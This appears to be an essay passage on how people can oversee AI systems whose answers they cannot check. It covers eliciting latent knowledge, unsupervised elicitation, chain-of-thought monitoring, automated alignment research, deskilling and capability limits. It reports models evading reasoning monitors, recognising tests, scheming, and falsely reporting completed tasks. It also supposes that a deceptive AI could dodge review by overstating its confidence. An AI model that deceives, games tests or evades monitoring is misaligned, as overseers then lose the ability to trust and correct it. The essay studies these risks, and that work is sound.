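The result also applies only to answers like those in the sample. Suppose pharmacologists can check the system's answers to 90% of the questions doctors ask, and nobody can check the rest. The system is wrong on 0.1% of the checkable questions and 30% of the others. It then has a 74% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error, even though about 3% of all its answers are wrong. Nearly all the errors are in answers nobody can check, so more checks of the same kind would not reveal them.

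Overseers can solve part of this problem when they can check answers but lack the resources to check them all. They can collect all the answers before choosing which ones to check, so that the system cannot take more care over those. The sample then represents every answer that people could have checked. Freivalds's test likewise requires the coin tosses to come after the AI's answer, so that the AI cannot tailor its answer to them.

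No similar method works for answers that nobody can check, however much effort they make. The hospital would need a reason to think that the system answers uncheckable questions in the same way as checkable ones, and the record of checked answers cannot provide one.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The way developers trained a system might give people a reason to trust its answers. But *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why a system may not have learned to tell the truth in general, even if developers rewarded true answers whenever they could check them.

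"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence that leads to a picture people like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine.

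To predict the picture correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers want it to report this, so they add a component, the "reporter", which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train the reporter on simple cases in which people know what happened.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get perfect scores. The "direct translator" puts the system's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree in the training cases because people are right in those cases. They differ when the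 video would fool a person, which is when the diamond's owner most needs an honest answer.

Training scores give developers no reason to expect the translator rather than the simulator. If people label some training cases wrongly, the simulator even scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI system finds ways around them.

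The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, later held a contest for solutions. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, whatever has really happened. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the system's internal calculations as a source of randomness to pick one of the stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would vary more but would be no more honest.

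Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the system considers most probable. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct by training on code that an engineer has labelled. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's opinion instead of whether the code is correct. The two differ only when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

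The theorem applies when developers choose between systems only by how well they perform in training. If the evaluator would make a mistake in even one situation outside the training data, this method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator, even when every evaluation in training was correct. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the system can learn, then every system that performs as well as possible will imitate the evaluator.

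Friedl and colleagues proved that such training cannot *guarantee* honesty. They left open how often it would produce an honest system in practice, so the word "impossibility" in their title makes the result sound stronger than it is. The theorem also does not cover methods that select systems by looking inside them. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same concepts. That may not hold in a field where AI surpasses people, and it could then be unclear what would count as an honest answer to a human question.

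### Looking inside and testing behaviour

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It presents a proof that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only text cannot distinguish an honest system from one that invents plausible answers. As a solution, it proposes using signals that the model, under standard training, cannot control independently.

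The activity of a model's artificial neurons might provide such a signal. In a method from 2022, researchers give a model each claim twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They look for a pattern of activity that takes confident, opposite values in the two cases, hoping it corresponds to what the model represents as true. Nobody has to label the claims as true or false. A later method has the model find the set of labels that fit together best, both logically and as predictors of one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that this matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks.

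Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, and made harder ones. They took school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. They also used public statements that differed in political leaning as well as accuracy. Many methods picked up whichever feature stood out most to the model, which for the political statements was leaning rather than accuracy.

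Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which nearly every example was harmless, and sets that mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The study used Llama 3.1 models, which were far weaker than the best systems of 2026. Stronger models may have more prominent representations of truth, but also of what people believe, and a method without reliable labels has no sure way to tell these apart.

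*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes instead that developers tell the model during training how good its current evaluator is, and vary the evaluator's quality over a wide range. When they use the model, they ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This might work if the model has learned how answers should change as evaluators improve. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so developers still have to hope that the model extrapolates correctly.

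Developers also read the reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write out before they answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that models in the class of its new GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitoring of this reasoning. The evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to do so, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Even so, a chain of thought with no signs of misconduct is now weaker evidence that the model isn't concealing any.

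Behavioural tests have a related problem. According to the news site Transformer, Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor, in its reasoning, that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that its own tests had therefore lost much of their value. If a model can recognise tests, it may behave well in them because it believes someone is watching, and the tests don't sample situations in which it believes no one is.

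### When AI supplies the evidence about AI

Each kind of evidence about a process has its own weaknesses, but all are open to the objection that AI systems increasingly write the training code, design the tests and interpret the results. People would then depend on AI for their knowledge of both the process and the field.

Leading developers already use AI to help develop AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, November 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate, and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk from the public version of its findings. Outsiders who want to judge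 this process therefore depend on METR as well as on Anthropic and its AI.

Such a chain of trust is a problem even if every system in it is honest. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who rely on a computational system, and the public that its errors could harm, must assess whether it is trustworthy rather than assume it is. They cannot do this if every available assessment comes from another system that they would also have to assess.

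Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute use the term "automation collapse" for one way in which automation fails to remove the need for human judgement. Suppose AI agents invent a new method for training safe systems. People do not study the agents' reasoning, but they test the method in experiments they designed themselves, and it passes.

To rely on this result, people need an argument that a method which passes these experiments is safe. They have to explain why an unsafe system would not also pass, and why the agents, after trying thousands of methods, did not just find one that exploits a gap in the experiments. This argument is about as demanding as the one they would need for a method they had invented themselves, so the automated plan has "collapsed" into a human-written safety plan. They can avoid this by examining the agents' own arguments for the method, but then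 they are back to judging content that may be very hard.

The researchers think automation can still be useful despite collapse, since agents could do most of the work much faster. They ask only that people examine an automated plan as carefully as a human one. They also suggest looking for a less automated version, because a good argument that a complicated automated plan is safe may also work for a plan in which people set more of the structure themselves.

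The collapse argument limits what process-based oversight can achieve, but it also shows why such oversight is worth having. People still have to judge the argument for trusting a process on its content. If that one argument is sound, it can cover a million answers that they would otherwise have to judge separately.

### Mistakes in a body of safety research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), also from the AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong when AI agents supply most of the evidence. It sets aside deliberate sabotage by the agents. In the plan it considers, each generation of agents helps to study the next. The findings go into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

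Bowkis and colleagues argue that this work involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is interpreting experiments. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results show about what the powerful system would do.

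They expect AI agents' mistakes on such tasks to be harder to find than human ones. When developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents also produce far more work than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper.

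A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the safety of a new system but rely on the same unproven assumption about how such systems behave. Suppose overseers initially think there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. Each study is certain to clear a system that is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of clearing one that is. If the studies' errors are independent and all ten clear the system, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

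Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every study would clear any system. After ten favourable results, the probability of scheming is about 2.5%, which is 100 times higher than if the assumption were certain to be true. Another thousand studies that make the same assumption could not bring it below 2.4%. Overseers would do better to examine the assumption, but first they have to notice that the studies share it.

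Scientists in other fields eventually correct such mistakes. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists had decades to correct their error, but developers who release a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get a chance to correct it.

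Much of this is prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite current failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting that it had completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but they acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily. Nobody can directly count the errors that everyone has missed, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to estimate them. One team could have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. Researchers could also give non-experts AI help with questions that experts can answer, and see how often the non-experts reach the right conclusion.

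### How far the replies succeed

One of Carlsmith's replies, in a 2025 essay that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, is that people do not have to start by overseeing agents far beyond human ability. Agents as good as the best human researchers would be enough to speed up safety research enormously, and people already have some experience of judging work at that level. But each generation of agents would help to assess a more capable one, so an early mistake could carry over into every later assessment.

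Carlsmith also observes that much AI safety research resembles ordinary experimental science. If an agent says that a training method makes models more honest, people can often test this claim in new experiments. He proposes automating such research first, then using the automated research to improve oversight of more conceptual work, where neither experiments nor proofs help much. This seems to be the best of the replies, because it begins where people can still judge results. It doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, since even a well-conducted experiment on current models doesn't establish how future models will behave.

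A third reply is that the same difficulties affect AI research in general. A company that wants AI to design drugs or business strategies needs to tell good work from bad, so it has a commercial reason to find better ways of evaluating AI. This is less reassuring for rare or delayed failures. A company soon notices when its software does not run, but may not notice that a safety study missed something until an accident happens.

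The regress can end wherever people make a check themselves instead of relying on another AI system. They can design an experiment, run a conventional program whose code they have read, or check a random sample of results by hand. The objection would be decisive only if people had no such checks left in any field that matters for judging AI systems. The practical danger is that people will stop making these checks because the AI's own checks take so much less effort.

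### Outside reviews of a developer's process

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing so far to an outside audit of such a process. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February 2026 report that the risk was very low. In October, METR reviewed a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized the outcome as METR questioning the method but affirming the conclusion.

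Both parts of that verdict can be right, because a weak method sometimes leads to a true conclusion. But someone who accepts this conclusion still has little reason to accept the next one the method produces. Reviewers with inside access can help find such weaknesses. For the earlier review, Anthropic gave METR unpublished material.

### What trust in a process can replace

Trust in a process can save people from judging every answer. The hospital could reasonably let doctors act on the system's answers about common drug combinations without checking each one, if pharmacologists keep checking a random sample and doctors would notice and could reverse most errors. People rely on laboratories and aircraft mechanics in a similar way.

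Trust in the process depends on content that people have judged for themselves. Someone has to establish that the sampled answers were right, that the unchecked answers are similar enough to the sampled ones, and that the tests measured what matters. If nobody could judge any AI output in any field, people would have no evidence that one process was better than another. The conclusion that oversight must rest on trust in the process is therefore too strong. In a field where people can't judge the answers, they can rely on the process only as far as they can judge evidence about it.

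When one error could be disastrous, even a long record of correct answers may not be enough. No hospital can check three million answers by hand to establish that fewer than one in a million is wrong, and a developer may get only one chance to find out whether a powerful new system is safe. In such cases people need independent reasons to accept the particular answer, or they have to choose an action that would be tolerable if the answer were wrong.

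A reliable process doesn't help anyone understand the field. A record of correct answers can justify relying on an AI without explaining why its answers are correct, just as the trials of metformin can justify prescribing the drug without explaining why it works.

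## Ways to keep human understanding independent

Even trust in a process depends on people who can judge some answers for themselves, and there may be fewer such people as AI takes over more work. Researchers, conference organisers and AI companies have proposed ways to prevent this. Some proposals would preserve people's skills, while others would make AI systems easier to understand or limit how capable the systems become.

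### Keeping people skilled

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone responsible for an AI system's work needs a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone who meets it can find faults in a plausible-sounding answer, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a case is outside the system's limits. They hold that a person needs all three abilities, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a doctor may notice that a recommended dose conflicts with a blood test but be unable to work out which is wrong.

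People can meet the threshold without doing the whole job by hand. A programmer has to know what a program assumes and how it could fail, but she doesn't have to remember the language's syntax. An employer could test her by planting a bug, taking away the AI, and seeing whether she can find and explain the bug. Hospitals could do the same with errors in patients' charts.

Lin and colleagues also want AI systems to ask users for their assumptions before giving an answer. They recognise that users may start typing anything to get past the question, so they suggest asking only when a case is new, uncertain or high-stakes. If people still can't meet the threshold, the institution should redesign the system, narrow the human role, or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it, because otherwise the overseer is there mainly to take the blame.

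No experiment has tested the proposal yet. Lin and colleagues say that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but they give no measurements of where that threshold is. An employer could still use their tests even if the decline turned out to be gradual.

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at these centres in the three months before the change and the three months after it.

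Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At these rates, doctors would miss about 60 more patients with adenomas per 1,000 examined. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work alone.

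The study did not compare them with doctors who had never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined *with* AI, also below the earlier rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more tired, since the study counted 1,382 examinations in those three months, up from 795 in the three months before. Lost skill could plausibly explain part of the drop, but the study can't show how much.

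Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, perhaps because they still had to play every tournament game without help. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that office workers also regularly work without AI, just as pilots are required to regularly fly without autopilot. In its example, a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts that AI has drafted. She may eventually stop noticing when an important clause is missing, because she learned to notice such things by drafting contracts herself.

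Practicing without AI takes time and sometimes reduces accuracy. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI and 25% without it. If they work without AI on one patient in ten, they will miss about five more patients with adenomas per 1,000. A radiologist can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by recording her own reading of a scan before she sees the AI's. This also gives the hospital two independent readings to compare, but it has to pay for her time.

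Practice can keep people at the level of a good human expert, but no higher. That is enough to oversee AI systems that work at about that level and to carry out checks that need only ordinary expertise, such as a laboratory test. But even daily practice would not let a grandmaster judge most of AlphaZero's moves.

### Explaining a paper on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has made explanation part of its selection process for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. They also worry about the number of submissions, since another conference in the field had just received 66% more than the year before.

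STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions and requires every listed author to be human. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI but not to have AI give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

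The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching them all once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, which is much less than reading the papers takes.

However, a recorded talk is a weaker test of understanding than a conversation. An author could rehearse an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt to ask what happens if an assumption changes. A live oral examination would be much harder to pass without understanding the paper, but it would take more of the reviewers' time. STOC describes its rules as experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the videos work.

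Such a rule can hold however capable AI becomes, as long as some author can learn to explain each result. But it delays correct results until an author can explain them. Alpöge could not fully explain the Riemann proof when he released it, so he might have struggled to make an acceptable video about it in November.

### Systems that people can follow

Another approach is to change the AI systems. Carter argues against slowing AI science down and recommends building systems designed to explain findings rather than make them, as a "translation layer" between AI and human scientists. But if scientists had to return to these systems for every new application, they would remain dependent on them, much like the readers in Chiang's story.

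People might not need AI to interpret for them if they only had to understand something small. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. Developers would need a "world model", which describes how a system's actions affect the world, and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system's actions meet the specification if the world model is correct. People could audit the model and the specification without following how the system chooses its actions.

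Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model might be an equation in which the water level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the reservoir. If the reservoir covers one square kilometre and takes in 200 cubic metres of water per second while releasing 150, the level rises 18 centimetres an hour. An engineer can check this equation against measurements. If a proof then shows that the level stays below ten metres for every inflow up to 200 cubic metres per second, she can rely on that limit even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

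The proof does not cover an inflow of 250, or a jammed gate if the model leaves out that possibility. This specification gap is much larger for a drug than for a dam, because nobody has a complete model of the human body. AI could help write one, but it might be too long for people to audit. The approach could therefore work with extremely capable AI, but only in fields that people can describe accurately in a model they can read.

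Where no such model exists, developers can at least train a system to write in steps small enough for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this with school maths problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its written solutions harder to check. So they also trained a much smaller model to judge the solutions, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted. To make the smaller model better at catching errors, they trained another version of the larger model to write wrong solutions that would fool it.

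As training continued, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the correct solutions, even though a small model had taken their place during training. But they became less accurate at judging solutions written to fool them, so the method can also produce more convincing errors. The clearer model also improved in accuracy only about half as much as a model trained solely to give correct answers.

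A model's written steps may also leave out some of the reasoning that led to its answer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has acknowledged that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. This matters less when someone is checking a proof than when an overseer is reading the steps to find out what the system is trying to do.

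### AI that teaches its user

Users can sometimes learn enough from a system to stop needing it, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have done. Whether this happens depends on how the system helps them. Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A second group used a tutor based on the same model, which gave hints that teachers had prepared and was instructed not to reveal answers. A third group had no AI.

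During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practiced without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

The GPT-4 tutor avoided most of the harm, but the large gains during practice did not carry over to the exam. Scores on assisted work are therefore poor evidence of what a person has learned. Newer systems may teach much better than GPT-4 did, but schools and employers will still have to test people without AI to find out what they have learned.

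Teachers also understood high school maths already, so they knew which hints would help and could mark the exam. In a field where AI surpasses people, the AI might have to write both the lessons and the exam, and users who had learned the AI's mistakes would get full marks for repeating them.

### New words for machine concepts

Concepts are harder to teach when they have no name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and AI systems divide the world into different concepts, so existing words often describe a system's concepts poorly. They propose coining words for human concepts that people want to teach to machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

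A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To add a word, the researchers give it a new list and adjust only those numbers until the word has the intended effect. They used one new word to control the length of a model's answers, and another to make its answers more varied.

Length and variety are ordinary human concepts, so these examples show people teaching words to a machine rather than learning from one. In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what their new words meant. They checked each explanation by replacing the word with it and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. Sometimes it did, even though the explanation contained words that people saw as unrelated to the concept. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms".

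That result suggests why naming a concept may not be enough for people to understand it. If a model explains a new word in terms that work for the model but mean nothing to people, they can use the word to control the model without knowing what it means. People have learned a concept only when they can recognise new examples of it without asking the model. Researchers could test this by having people sort unfamiliar examples and comparing their choices with the model's. If the choices matched for concepts that AI systems had found for themselves, that would also be good evidence that people can understand those concepts.

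### Dividing the judging between people and AI

People can contribute to oversight even when AI is more accurate overall, if they are better at some of the judgements. A Google DeepMind team explained this idea in a blog post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues' *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), and reported its results in a 2025 paper with the same title. An AI system did better than people at the team's task, which was to decide whether statements in AI answers were factually correct.

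The team let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave the rest to people. The combination was more accurate than either the AI or people alone. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 statements, and the AI is confident about 800 of them:

| Who judges | Right when AI is confident (of 800) | Right when AI is unsure (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
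| AI alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| People alone | 640 | 150 | 790 |
| AI if confident, people otherwise | 760 | 150 | 910 |

People are less accurate than the AI overall, but they raise the total by 30 because they do better on the cases that are difficult for it.

The team also gave people an AI assistant. This made them more accurate, but when they judged every statement they still did no better than the AI alone. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and an explanation. They were better at deciding when to trust it when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the case for independent grounding, since people who see the evidence can form their own view.

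The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, the AI makes 40 mistakes in cases it is confident about, and no person reviews them. A deceptive AI system could avoid review by reporting high confidence. Overseers can partly guard against this by also judging a random sample of the confident cases.

The right division also changes as AI improves. If a new version got 170 of the 200 difficult statements right, giving them to people would lower the total by 20. The paper calls complementarity a "moving target" and says that developers must keep adjusting both the threshold and the assistance. (The team chose its threshold using the same data on which it measured the results, so the reported benefit may be somewhat too high.)

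The approach works only as long as people improve accuracy in some group of cases that can be identified beforehand. Once they no longer do, giving every case to the AI is the most accurate option. People might still have reason to judge some cases themselves, to keep their skills or to notice if the system changes, but they would have to accept more mistakes in those cases.

### Limits on capability

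In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposes that developers limit how far AI gets ahead of people. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to be how well people can monitor the models.

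OpenAI would use perplexity together with other evaluations to compare models. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. For example, if a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.61)/2, or 1.15. Its perplexity would be about 3.2, as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time.

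Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures eight days earlier. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. OpenAI's systems began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

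If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that could do original mathematics. Pachocki said it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear as loss falls from 0.7 to 0.68, but doesn't know which. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

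Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The main one is that developers measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses what the model gains from later reinforcement learning. The details are in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply that includes these figures for OpenAI's models:

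| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki had listed this weakness himself.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

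Kaplan still worries that limiting the first stage would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he reports that Anthropic's larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests than its smaller ones. He concedes that the largest model was also the most aware of being tested, which makes its good score harder to interpret.

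Kaplan proposes that developers use several measures instead of one number. They would keep loss as an early warning and also track finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a new model would have to wait some days before it could help with research on more capable AI. This would be harder to cheat than a single limit, but it would require more judgement, and companies could dispute each part of it.

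Neither company's proposal measures whether people can still understand a field. Loss and capability scores describe AI, but whether people must rely on it also depends on how good their own explanations, experiments and training are. AI also improves faster in some fields than in others. By the time Pachocki proposed a limit, AI had already surpassed unaided experts in parts of mathematics, where people can check proofs with conventional software. A single limit low enough to prevent dependence in economics, where results are hard to check, would also rule out mathematical results that people could have verified easily.

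### What limits would cost

The clearest drawback of a limit is that people would lose some benefits or receive them later. If a more capable system would have found a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 20,000 more deaths. Doctors could have tested that treatment in a trial, as they did with metformin, so preserving human understanding is a weak reason to forgo results that people can test well, though a better one where tests are poor and mistakes are hard to reverse.

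Competition may also make a limit hard to keep. OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether other companies were being equally careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced on 30 November that his company would delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. Companies may be willing to hold back for a few weeks, but probably not for years unless their rivals do the same.

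Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lead is six to seven months, but would be 13 to 14 months if China could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. The article concludes that restricting American developers would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

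This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since governments may not act on such estimates. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer. If a government always wants a larger lead, it will never think it is safe to slow down.

A limit could also fail suddenly. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole its methods, AI could improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because it would provide more time and because other rules could later restrict the build-up of unused methods.

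### Unavoidable and chosen dependence

Some dependence on AI is unavoidable. For example, the shortest argument for a result may be too long for even a well-organised group to follow, in which case people can only use the result without understanding it or decline to use it.

In other cases, people could avoid depending on AI but decide not to spend the time or money. A hospital can schedule colonoscopies without AI, a conference can question its authors, and a developer can accept a less accurate model that writes clearer solutions. When they don't, someone can be held responsible for that decision.

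When a society chooses to depend on AI, individuals may be unable to avoid it. A patient can't make her hospital keep its doctors practiced at working without AI. A law firm that pays its staff to draft contracts without AI may lose clients to one that doesn't, even if every firm would prefer to keep those skills. Each firm might then have no choice on its own, but a professional rule that applied to all of them could give them one. Agreed limits on capability are meant to give AI developers the same kind of choice.

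The blogger thezvi makes a stronger claim in *Being Against Handoverism*, which criticises plans to let AI take charge. He argues that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids this without being at least as bad. Even if he is right, handing over control is unavoidable only once such systems exist, and people can still choose whether to build them.

Institutions that choose to depend on AI may not always be able to reverse that choice. A hospital that stops training doctors to work without AI can start again while some of its staff still know how. If it waits until they have all retired, it will have to depend on AI for the years it takes to train new doctors.
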